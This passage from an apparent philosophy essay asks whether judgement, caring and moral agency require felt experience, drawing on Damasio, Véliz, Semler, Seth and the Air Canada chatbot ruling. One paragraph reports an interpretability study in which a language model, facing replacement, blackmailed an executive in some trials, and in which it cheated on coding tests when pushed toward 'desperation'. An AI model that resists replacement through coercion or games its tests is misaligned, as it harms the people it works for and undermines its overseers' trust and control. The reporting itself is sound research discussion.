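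Bechara and colleagues reply that reversing a habit requires a "stop" signal, which is itself a somatic marker. They add that many of these patients do very well on a sorting test in which the rule keeps changing, and that in the card game they switch away from a deck after a loss but return to it sooner than other people. This is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If any signal that stops a losing habit counts as emotional, the results from the shuffled decks cannot be evidence against the importance of emotion.

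The skin measurements have held up only moderately well. In the original game, the bad decks also had more variable results, so players might have sweated because the outcome was uncertain rather than because the deck was bad. Maia and McClelland cite a modified game in which the good decks were more variable. Players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but chose them anyway. Bechara and colleagues proposed that this sweating was a positive marker. That is possible, but it would mean a player couldn't decide whether to take a card from sweating alone.

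In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) pooled 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory skin responses and success in the game, which would mean that differences in sweating account for about 5% of the differences in performance. Few of the studies they reviewed reported following the standard procedures. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports an experiment with changing payoffs in which several tests did not support the hypothesis. It also describes an earlier experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which participants played well although their skin responses did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage.

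So the patients' difficulty is real, but the card game is weak evidence that bodily emotion guides healthy people's choices. Dunn and colleagues concluded in 2006 that the theory was elegant but needed more evidence to remain tenable.

Suppose that Damasio is nevertheless right about the cause. One can still describe what the patients lack without mentioning feeling. Bechara and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Julie Stout, according to which the patients follow the latest result where other people take account of all of them. A simple learning rule shows what difference this makes. The player keeps an estimate V of what a deck pays, and after each card with result r moves the estimate some fraction a of the way toward r:

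new V = V + a(r − V)

Suppose two players each start with an expectation of zero for deck B. Each draws nine winning cards from it, then the card with the $1,250 penalty, then two more winning cards. The player with a = 0.1 now expects to lose about $29 on the next card. The player with a = 0.9 expects to win about $89, because the last two wins have almost cancelled the effect of the loss. The first player will avoid deck B if the other decks look better, while the second will return to it. A program could use either value of a, and nobody would suppose that a program using 0.1 felt more than one using 0.9.

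Defenders of Damasio can fairly reply that the card game leaves out much of what real decisions involve. The game tells players what to aim for and states every result in dollars. It supplies what economists call the payoffs, and players only have to predict which deck will deliver them. E.V.R.'s worst decisions were about friends and business partners, where he had to work out for himself what mattered and how much. If emotion is needed for judgement, it is more likely to be needed in decisions like these, which the card game barely tests.

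### Whether the emotion has to be felt

Even if good judgement in humans requires emotion, it does not follow that it requires experience. The best-known theory of how emotion guides judgement, Damasio's, doesn't require the emotion to be felt. Damasio uses "emotion" mainly for a set of changes in the body and brain, and "feeling" for the experience of them. Bechara and colleagues say repeatedly that a marker may be "conscious or not". In their view, the process that produces the anticipatory skin response is mostly unconscious, though people sometimes become aware of it as a gut feeling.

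The patients cannot settle the question, for much the same reason that Parks could not. Their bodily reactions and their feelings both changed, so it is unclear which change impaired their judgement. They were also conscious. They could see the cards and presumably felt something when they lost. Their cases are therefore evidence that experience is not enough for good judgement, which few people would deny, but they are not evidence about beings without experience.

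Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which a person with brain damage, often to a region called the insula, feels pain but does not seem to mind it. The psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described it in the 1920s. Patients say that a pinprick hurts and can say where, but they may smile during the test and make no effort to pull away. Their pain no longer makes them want it to stop, as pain usually does.

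These patients seem to feel pain without caring about it. Whether this shows that caring is something other than feeling depends on what they have lost. The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that pain ordinarily has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that these patients have only the first. The unpleasant part is an example of valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. If Grahek is right, the patients have lost a kind of feeling, and a defender of premise 3 can say that caring requires it. The philosopher Colin Klein argues instead that they have lost a more basic concern for their own bodies, without which pain does not matter to them. This would explain why some of them also fail to react to threats that do not hurt, such as a gesture toward the face. If Klein is right, caring comes first, and pain hurts in the ordinary way only for someone who already cares about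 her body. That fits Haugeland's idea of a stake better than it fits premise 3. The cases are too few, and the reports too brief, to decide between these readings.

The opposite case, in which something affects a person's behaviour as an emotion does but she feels nothing, would count against premise 3. The psychologists Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge have argued that this happens. In experiments published with Julia Wilbarger in 2005, they briefly showed people happy or angry faces, each followed so quickly by a neutral face that the participants did not notice the expression, and then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones, and in a second experiment they were willing to pay more for the drink. But the faces made no difference to how they rated their mood.

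Winkielman and Berridge interpret this as a fully unconscious emotional reaction, meaning that the participants were unaware of both the reaction and its cause. Berridge's animal research makes this more plausible, since brain structures that evolved early can produce liking and wanting reactions.

Maia and McClelland's objection about the card game applies here too. Participants may have felt a slight change of mood that a rating scale was too coarse to detect, or that had faded before anyone asked about it. If the finding stands, it shows that an unfelt state can alter how much someone values a drink, which is a small version of what Damasio's markers do. It would not show that a person could care about her children, or about justice, in this way. Those concerns last for years and survive reflection, and the participants have feelings at other times.

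### A Vulcan's concerns

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a being that is conscious, unlike a zombie, but has no valence. He calls it a Vulcan, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (Shepherd, 2024) quotes his description of a being that experiences no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering but still has serious goals, such as advancing science or helping others. Unlike E.V.R., a Vulcan does what its goals require.

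The debate has been about whether a Vulcan's life matters morally, but the arguments depend on whether anything matters to the Vulcan. David DeGrazia discusses angels who are conscious, feel nothing good or bad, and aim to do what is right. He doubts that they have anything at stake, because they do not care "emotionally" whether they succeed. Shepherd connects this with Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. If being attracted to something means feeling drawn to it, nothing is good for the Vulcan. Chalmers thinks that killing a Vulcan would still be monstrous. Jonathan Birch holds that a rational being that reflects on its projects and endorses them has interests, whether or not it feels frustrated when they fail.

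Shepherd finds both sides somewhat compelling, and an example shows why. Suppose a Vulcan doctor has a patient who is getting worse. She stays late, looks for a treatment she has missed, gives up her holiday, and changes how she works after the patient dies. If she never feels anxious or sad, DeGrazia would say that she has pursued an aim without caring about it. But she has done nearly everything we look for when judging whether a doctor cares, and the patient might well prefer her to a colleague who feels terrible but does less to help.

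One objection is that Vulcans are impossible, because any mind that could pursue such goals would have some valenced experience, if only a sense of effort or curiosity. Shepherd agrees that human thought is full of such experiences but doubts that the connection is necessary, since we easily talk about unconscious desires. Still, perhaps no being could in practice sustain a goal for years without anything like satisfaction. The case of E.V.R. gives some support to this possibility, because he lost direction along with feeling.

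If Vulcans are possible and do care, premise 3 is harder to defend. A Vulcan has experience, as the premise requires, but only neutral experience, such as seeing a colour or following a proof, and it is hard to see how that could make the Vulcan care about a goal. Birch suggests that what matters is that the Vulcan consciously registers the success or failure of its projects. Shepherd replies that a zombie would register them too, and asks what doing so consciously adds. He is writing about moral status, but the same question arises about caring. A defender of premise 3 does better to agree with DeGrazia that caring requires valence, though this means denying that the Vulcan doctor cares about her patient.

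### Emotion concepts in a language model

Language models make the question less hypothetical, because researchers can look for states in them that work like emotions and then alter those states. The "panic" that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude was only a concept available to the model. A second group at Anthropic went further in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and recorded the model's internal states as it processed the stories. From these states they calculated a direction for each emotion, roughly like the direction the Jacobian lens gives for each word. They could then strengthen or weaken an emotion by adding or subtracting its direction while the model did something else.

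In one test, an early version of the model acted as a company's email assistant. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" direction increased the rate of blackmail, and adding the "calm" direction reduced it. In another test, the model had to write code to requirements it could not honestly meet, and the "desperate" direction made it more likely to cheat. Sometimes it cheated more even though its written reasoning stayed composed, so the effect did not depend on its sounding desperate.

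The researchers changed the states and saw behaviour change, which is better evidence about function than a correlation, such as the one between sweating and success at cards. A state that represents a situation as bad and changes how the system responds has part of the role that Damasio gave to somatic markers, even though the model has no body. The model behaved worse in desperate states and better in calm ones. Bechara and colleagues similarly grant that, on certain tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than other people.

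The experiment cannot show whether Claude feels desperate, because the result would have been the same either way. The researchers do not claim that Claude feels it. Their method is a particular reason for caution, because they found the directions using stories about invented characters. A model trained on human writing needs to represent desperation to predict what desperate people do, and it may use the same representation when it plays an assistant in trouble.

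There is also reason to doubt that these states amount to caring, even on a functional account. The researchers found that the states mostly track the emotion relevant to the passage the model is reading or about to write, and do not persist like a mood. Caring in Haugeland's sense belonged to a whole life, and the Vulcan doctor's concern for her patient lasted for weeks and led her to give up a holiday. A state that makes blackmail more likely while the model writes one email is closer to the effect of a briefly flashed face on a thirsty person than to caring of that kind.

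## The moral zombie and whether moral agency needs experience

E.V.R. still had some feelings, and a Vulcan sees colours, so neither case shows whether a being with no experience at all could care about anything or take responsibility for it. The zombie that Levy and Madva argued over is such a being. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) uses a version of it to test whether moral agency depends on experience.

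A moral zombie behaves exactly like a moral agent. It gives to charity and protects vulnerable people, or it insults, threatens and betrays them. But it feels no joy when it saves a life and no guilt when it kills. Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, agrees that we can imagine such a creature doing good and harm, but hurricanes also do harm and nobody thinks they are agents. She argues that we can't imagine the zombie as a moral agent, meaning a being that acts for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible. She adds that partial moral zombies already exist, because algorithms that feel nothing help to decide who gets a job or goes to prison.

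### What cannot feel cannot value

Véliz's argument concerns sentience, by which she means the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. It runs roughly as follows.

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is like.
2. A being that feels nothing lacks this knowledge, and nothing can be a value for it.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
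4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are neither autonomous, since they have no values of their own to govern themselves by, nor accountable, since they cannot recognise other people's moral claims.

The first step doesn't require experience of every kind of pain. People who have never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt other pains. Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an internal "moral lab". When we consider doing something, we imagine how it would feel to the people affected, and we feel drawn to the idea or repelled by it. These feelings also move us to act. Here she follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never motivate anyone without an accompanying passion.

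On her account, a machine's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. This fairly describes the payoffs in the economists' model of a decision. Hating getting wet gives a person a reason to take an umbrella, but storing a 5 beside "wet" does not give a program one.

The third step depends on a distinction between reasons and instructions. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. A human helper might do the same because the woman's arms hurt. Véliz says the woman's pain is part of an instruction for the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve her and no idea what aching arms feel like. She has similar doubts about a zombie that stops treading on someone's foot after being told it hurts. The zombie does the right thing, but it is unclear whether the pain was its reason.

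Véliz also argues more directly that algorithms lack autonomy. She takes eight meanings of the word from Nomy Arpaly and rejects six of them as tests of moral agency. She rejects managing without help, for instance, because a tornado can do that. The remaining two are self-governance and responsiveness to reasons. Her example is an algorithm that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. It cannot wonder whether this is wrong or resign, and people can change what it does only by reprogramming it, not by persuading it with an argument.

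This part of Véliz's case looks dated, since people now argue with chatbots all the time and the chatbots often change their answers. That may not be responding to reasons in the sense Véliz has in mind, but the difference is no longer obvious from the outside. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes a stricter test, on which a system has its own ethics if it can work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds that they conflict. Lu compares Deep Blue, which won at chess through massive search and evaluation rules that people had written, with AlphaGo, which found moves in the game of Go that professionals then studied. Lu thinks that current language models fail the test for ethics, but leaves open whether a system that passed it would also need consciousness to be responsible. Véliz would say that it would. Her claim about sentience therefore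 doesn't depend on how flexible algorithms are, and it needs an argument that doesn't rely on their being inflexible.

She gives two answers to the reply that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. Her first is that machines may never manage to act like moral agents, because they follow proxies for what matters. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, then others. This is a claim about how well machines can perform, and it applies best to machines that follow written rules. Her second answer is that if we treat algorithms as responsible, the people who design and deploy them will escape blame. The danger is real, but it doesn't show that responsibility needs sentience. An employer can be to blame along with an employee, and a company could be to blame for its software even if the software were a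 moral agent.

### Weapons and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) reached a similar conclusion six years before Véliz, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, about weapons that would choose their own targets. Their first objection is that no set of rules can capture morality, so applying it takes judgement, which a rule-following machine lacks. Their second would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, because it would spare civilians but not for the reason that makes sparing them right.

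Purves and colleagues considered two standard accounts of acting for a reason. On the first, a belief and a desire together produce the act, as when a person opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that this will let it in. On the second, the person takes some fact to count in favour of what she does. They held that a machine cannot meet either condition because it has no beliefs, desires or similar attitudes.

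To show why this matters, Purves and colleagues compared autonomous weapons with two kinds of soldier. One kills only legitimate targets, but out of racism. The other is a sociopath who obeys the rules but is unmoved by moral considerations. Most of us would be uneasy about a state that deliberately recruited such soldiers, however well they behaved. The sociopath is the closer match because a machine has no bad motives. Purves and colleagues thought this objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers. So they allowed that a machine might do the job better and still lack something whose absence counts against using it, which is a modest form of the standing claim.

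Their argument doesn't appear to be about experience. In *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, Bernáth (2021) points out that many philosophers regard beliefs and desires as dispositions to behave in certain ways, which a machine could have. He thinks the argument works only if recognising a reason requires being conscious of something such as a child's suffering, and someone then has to show that it does.

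### Semler's robot

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require experience. She imagines a team of engineers and philosophers who set out to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. The robot does have access consciousness, which Semler considers necessary. She then argues that the team could build each of four capacities that a moral agent needs.

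The robot must be able to act and not merely move, which on the usual view requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler thinks many of these states involve no feeling in humans. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, so she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to hold that belief. Thea wants a marker so she can write on a whiteboard, but she need not feel any longing for it. Most theories define such states by what they do.

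Desire is the most difficult of these. Thea wants the marker because she wants to share what she knows, and if we keep asking why, we may arrive at something she would enjoy or find fulfilling. Semler replies that the final desire may be an abstract aim with no feeling attached, and that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect of the desire and not part of it. This is a good answer to the theory that desire consists of pleasure. But Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, and we recognise their unfelt states as beliefs and desires partly because of how they fit into lives that contain feeling. Even if any one desire can be unfelt, as Thea's desire for the marker is, it doesn't follow that all of a being's desires can be. Semler needs this stronger claim, and her examples don't establish it.

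The second capacity is having moral concepts, such as wrongness, equality and pain. Pain is the hardest case for Semler, who distinguishes knowing how pain feels from the concept we use to think about other people's pain. Someone with that concept knows that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. The robot would know all this without knowing how pain feels, and Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for it to know its obligations.

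The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She can say that a tomato is red, but he thinks she cannot grasp how colours affect moods, because that depends on how they look. He argues that, in the same way, nobody fully grasps wrongness without moral emotions. Semler answers that the blind woman surely has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue calms people and even why it does. This seems right as an argument about having a concept, but it leaves open how the robot would know that causing pain is bad. It could observe that animals avoid pain, but it would also observe them avoiding bright light and loud noises. People can tell it that pain is worse than these, but the robot would have to rely on their testimony for something they know partly from having been in pain.

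Moral agents must also respond to moral reasons. Semler divides this third capacity into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as counting for or against an action, and changing one's decision accordingly. Suppose Aleks would injure a bystander if he took the quick path home. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury against taking that path, and go another way. A robot could do all three. If it believes that helping a stranger is right, and wants to do what is right, then it acts for a moral reason when it helps. Purves and colleagues used the same belief-and-desire account to reach the opposite conclusion. Semler replies that their worry about rules concerns how engineers program machines, and that a machine need not follow a rulebook.

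Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of a reason. Semler replies that people often decide well when they feel nothing in particular or when their feelings pull the other way, and that most philosophers reject the theory that we only ever act to get pleasant feelings. But that theory is about what motives aim at, so rejecting it doesn't show that motives can be unfelt. A man who comforts a friend for the friend's sake is not after a pleasant feeling, yet the concern that moves him may itself be something he feels. Semler's robot would need an unfelt desire that motivates it the way his concern motivates him, so Véliz's objection leads back to the one about desire.

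The fourth capacity is moral understanding, which takes more than getting the answer right. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, in which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and reason correctly about similar cases. None of this seems to require feeling. Some philosophers also require empathy, and cite psychopaths, who are often good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling. Véliz mentions evidence that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best tend to be the most callous. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their trouble lies in governing themselves. Because psychopaths have experience and the robot has none, their case cannot settle whether moral understanding requires experience.

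The most serious objection to Semler is Véliz's claim that a moral agent needs at least some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. Semler doubts that a little experience could make such a difference. Mel, for example, has been sad, but that doesn't mean she understands depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that she does. Nobody can imagine what an octopus feels, yet we understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. These examples show that experience of the same kind is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral understanding, but not that a being with no experience at all could have it. Mel's sadness may be necessary even though it isn't sufficient, and we worry about the octopus because we know from our own case that suffering is bad.

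Semler admits that everyone in her examples is conscious and that her conclusion is partly speculative. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to her opponents, who must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why knowing how it feels would help with the rest of morality. The second is harder to explain. A torturer who had never felt pain would plausibly fail to understand what he was doing, but it is much less plausible that someone dividing an inheritance between two sisters needs to have felt pain to see that an equal split is fair.

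If Semler is right, we cannot object to robot judges simply by saying that they are not moral agents. We would have to explain why the particular decision needs a conscious agent.

### Bernáth on the usual argument

Most earlier defences of responsible machines used a different argument, which Bernáth calls the Extension Argument and finds in Daniel Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage. It starts from the claim that science has found no place for experience among the causes of behaviour, and concludes that there is no deep difference in responsibility between a person and a sufficiently advanced machine. Whether to hold either responsible should then depend on whether doing so has good results. It might have good results with machines if they could take the prospect of blame into account. On this view, being responsible is just being something that it is useful to hold responsible.

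Bernáth thinks the parts of this argument undermine one another. It uses science to reject the widespread conviction that responsibility requires consciousness, but then relies on a far more contested moral theory about good results. If the lack of physical evidence that experience causes anything is a reason to deny that it does, it is equally a reason to deny that experience exists. We may know from our own case that experience exists, but it seems just as obvious from our own case that pain makes us pull our hand away when a hammer hits a finger. And if nobody felt anything, it would be hard to say what made any result good or bad.

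He also makes two other objections. The first is that nobody knows whether blaming machines would do more good than harm, since philosophers don't even agree on whether blaming people does. The second is that usefulness seems the wrong test of responsibility. To find out who was responsible for a fire, we ask what people did before it started, not what would happen if we blamed them.

These criticisms don't apply to Semler, because she accepts that experience guides and motivates people and she doesn't define responsibility by its usefulness. Her position is less secure against two considerations that Bernáth says any defence of responsible machines has to overcome. One is that a robot nurse could follow every rule of good care without knowing why the rules are good, whereas people know what neglect feels like. This is close to Véliz's objection, which Semler has only partly answered.

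The other is about blame. If you blamed someone and she replied that she saw why you were angry, felt no shame, and would act differently in future, Bernáth thinks you would wonder what the point of blaming her had been. Semler grants that praise meant to make someone happy would be wasted on her robot, but holds that the robot could still deserve it. She also concedes that she won't persuade people who, like Madva, treat emotion as part of responsibility itself. Her argument is therefore stronger when responsibility means answering for a choice than when it also includes what blame adds.

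Bernáth allows that engineers may build machines without experience that handle morally complex situations properly, even though the machines would not understand why the rules they follow are good. So he, too, defends a claim about standing, not the view that such machines must decide badly.

### Whether experience makes a difference to behaviour

Véliz and Semler both discuss a being that acts as we do but feels nothing. Whether such a being could exist depends on how experience relates to behaviour, and the main views on this have very different consequences for machines.

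According to epiphenomenalism, brain processes cause both our behaviour and our experiences, but the experiences cause nothing. Suppose a judge hears a burglary victim say that she can no longer sleep, feels sorry for her, and passes a longer sentence. If epiphenomenalism is true, the judge's brain produced the sentence, and the feeling of sympathy only accompanied it. A machine that carried out equivalent processes would pass the same sentence. In principle, a machine could then do anything a judge does, so the performance claim would fail.

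The standing claim could survive, but it would oddly base the special standing of a human judge's decision on something that has never influenced a decision. Véliz could not easily accept this, because she thinks feelings move us to act. If a zombie behaves just as we do, some unfelt process must move it to act just as effectively, and Semler can ask why that process doesn't count as valuing.

Functionalists hold that the right organisation is enough for experience. If they are right, a machine organised like the judge's mind in the relevant respects would feel sympathy too, and a zombie with that organisation is impossible. Premise 3 could then be true without keeping machines from judging, since some machines would meet its requirement. The performance claim might even be true, in the sense that anything able to judge well would have experience. Semler's engineers might also be unable to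 keep to their restriction, because a robot with all four capacities would be conscious.

This doesn't mean that every machine that behaves like a judge has experience. In principle, a machine could give all the right answers by looking them up in an impossibly large table, and few functionalists would say the table has feelings. Functionalists also disagree about how much of the brain's organisation matters. What Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude is relevant if a workspace is enough, but language models fall far short if the details of individual neurons matter. AI researchers are divided too. *AI and Consciousness*, a book draft by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100.

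The remaining view is that experience affects behaviour in a way that only living tissue can. This is the view that would give the performance claim a lasting basis against machines, and it has gained able defenders.

### The case for living tissue

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is the best known of them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. One of his reasons is that the same computer program can run on many different machines, whereas what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is made of. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, gives the example of neurons that interact with metabolism, so that a complete simulation of the brain would have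 to simulate metabolism as well. Seth argues that even this would only be a simulation, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

The brain constantly predicts and corrects the state of the body, including its temperature and heartbeat, to keep it alive. Seth also thinks that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside, and that they register how things are going for an organism that must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. This is the most promising support for premise 3 so far, because it would explain why caring and feeling go together. Haugeland said that understanding requires a stake, and a living thing has one from the start, unlike a laptop, which doesn't have to do anything to continue existing.

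The philosopher Ned Block reaches a similar position by a different argument. He has long held that consciousness involves more than the "functional" side of inputs and outputs, according to the introduction to his interview on the podcast Mindscape. In a 2025 article, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, he distinguishes a role from its realiser. Fragility, the tendency to break when hit, is a role. Its realiser is the physical structure that makes a thing break, which differs between a wine glass and a biscuit. Theories of consciousness mostly describe roles, such as sharing information across the brain. But the creatures we are confident are conscious have both the roles and the biology, so it is hard to learn from studying them which one matters. Advanced AI is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles matter most, and a worse one if the biological realisers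 do.

Functionalists have several answers, the best known of which is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying she feels fine. If experience needs living neurons, it must fade or vanish at some point without her being able to notice or mention it, which is hard to believe. Seth can reply that no chip could do everything a neuron does, because so much of what a neuron does is part of staying alive. He may be right, but then the thought experiment fails because the chips don't duplicate the neurons' function, and a functionalist can still say that experience depends on function.

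The storm comparison is open to a similar reply. A commenter in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. So whether a simulated brain would feel depends on whether feeling is more like rain or addition, which is the point in dispute. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, takes Seth's view seriously but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth himself thinks that conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. His view therefore supports premise 4 for today's computers, but not for every machine anyone could build.

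Seth and Block argue about what it takes to have experience, but the performance claim requires that feeling contribute something to judgement that no unfelt process can supply. Even if experience requires living tissue, a process without experience might do the same work in judgement, just as a mechanical pump can replace a heart in keeping a patient's blood moving. If software can do this, Seth could be right about consciousness and machines could still judge as well as people do. Those machines would be close to Véliz's moral zombies, and only the standing claim would be left to argue about.

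If that stronger thesis is true, machines should go on failing at certain moral tasks even as they improve at everything else. If Véliz is right about proxies, they should go wrong in new situations where the usual signs of harm mislead, as a child's tears do at a vaccination. She also quotes David Shoemaker's remark that a being without feelings would find all its options "on an equal footing", so machines should have trouble telling the important from the trivial. Bernáth says that people use their own experience to revise the morality they inherit. A machine should therefore be slow to recognise a kind of harm that nobody has yet described.

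The last prediction would be the most informative to test, because language models learn from what people have written. A model may rank humiliation as worse than inconvenience only because many people who had felt both wrote about them. Good judgement in familiar cases would therefore show that a judge need not have felt these things, but not that such judgement could have developed if nobody ever had. A fair test would describe an unfamiliar situation, such as a new way of monitoring staff, to models and to people who had never experienced it, and compare how well each group predicted what would bother the staff most.

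If the model failed, the cause might be a lack of memory, information about bodies, or the right training, all of which engineers can change without making anything alive. Only a failure that continued after these changes would be good evidence that judgement needs living tissue.

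## The airline chatbot and whether a machine can commit itself

Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a machine could understand its reasons for acting. Standing by what one has told somebody seems easier, and people do it every day without any theory of morality. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who, if anyone, must stand by what a chatbot had said.

### What the chatbot said and who paid

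Rivers (2024) sets out the facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare if they sent in a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page on which Air Canada said it would not consider claims made after the journey. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, booked flights in both directions at full price, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after many emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had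 noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada did not pay the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason for this view. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought the airline was in effect describing the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason for customers to think one page was more reliable than another, and did not expect them to check the pages against each other.

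Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. To establish this, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave out misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Rivers also made two addition errors, which Smith would presumably call a failure of reckoning rather than judgment, and they cost Moffatt $20.

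The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and Sookman (2024), in a comment on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance. The chatbot may itself have been such a tool. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system it was, and Rivers didn't need to know to decide the case.

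It is hard to say who was committed to the refund. The chatbot described it, but nothing in the decision suggests that the chatbot did anything to bring it about. Air Canada had to answer for the statement, and its employees gave reasons that Rivers found inadequate. Moffatt bore the loss for fifteen months, until the order shifted it to the airline. Nobody bound themselves, in the sense of adopting a course and keeping to it. The airline's policy was never to give refunds of this kind, so the law made it pay for a course it had not chosen. Rivers awarded damages for misrepresentation, which compensate a person for being misled rather than enforce a promise. The damages were the difference between the full and reduced fares, so Moffatt still received roughly what the chatbot had described.

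The tribunal held the airline responsible without asking whether the chatbot was conscious. If the airline's defence had succeeded, Moffatt would have had a claim against the chatbot, which had no money and nobody to represent it. That is a good reason to hold companies responsible for present chatbots, but it leaves open whether a better-equipped machine could bind itself.

### A goal that the agent keeps

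Much of the work on artificial agents draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. According to Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, most philosophers had treated intentions as reducible to beliefs and desires. Bratman argued that intentions have a distinct role, and described them as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lists several of the roles he gave them. An intention requires the agent to find a way of doing what she intends, rules out other plans that conflict with it, and makes her keep track of whether her attempts succeed and try again if they fail.

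Suppose someone in Vancouver intends to be in Toronto tomorrow. She has to find a flight, she can't accept a dinner invitation in Vancouver for the same evening, and if the booking page crashes she loads it again. If she only wished she were in Toronto, she might do none of these things. This account is functional because it distinguishes the intention from the wish entirely by what she does and what else she is prepared to plan.

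Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned parts of Bratman's account into logic by stating exactly when an agent may drop a goal. They meant their principles to serve as specifications for artificial agents as well as an approximate theory of human action. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised version of the central definition, the persistent goal:

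PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL( [BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)], GOAL(x, ◇p) )

Here x is the agent, p is the state of affairs it aims at, and q is its reason for doing so. BEL and GOAL stand for what the agent believes and wants. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", ◇p means that p will be true at some time, and □¬p means that p will never be true. So an agent is committed to p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes one of three things: that p has come about, that p never will, or that q no longer holds. An agent that ignores the third condition is "fanatically" committed.

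We can apply this to an imaginary airline refund program. Let p be "Moffatt has the refund" and q be "Moffatt is entitled to it". The program must keep working toward the payment until the money has arrived, or until it determines that payment is impossible or that Moffatt was not entitled to a refund. It may not stop because paying has become a nuisance or because the airline is short of cash, and being held to a goal in this way is close to what binding oneself means.

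How strong the commitment is depends on q. If q were "the refund costs us less than $500", the program would satisfy the definition and still drop Moffatt's claim as soon as the refund appeared to cost $500 or more. If q were "I still feel like it", there would hardly be a commitment at all. An agent can also escape a commitment by deceiving itself, because the conditions for dropping it depend on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. People often do this by persuading themselves that what they promised has become impossible.

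The definition also had a more technical weakness. Creel and colleagues report an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who noticed that in Cohen and Levesque's original theory a persistent goal could come true even if the agent did nothing about it. Under certain assumptions, the agent only had to want something improbable and not come to think it impossible. Creel and colleagues fixed this by assuming that agents do not procrastinate forever, so a committed agent must at some point have a plan and believe that it is carrying it out.

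### Owing something to another person

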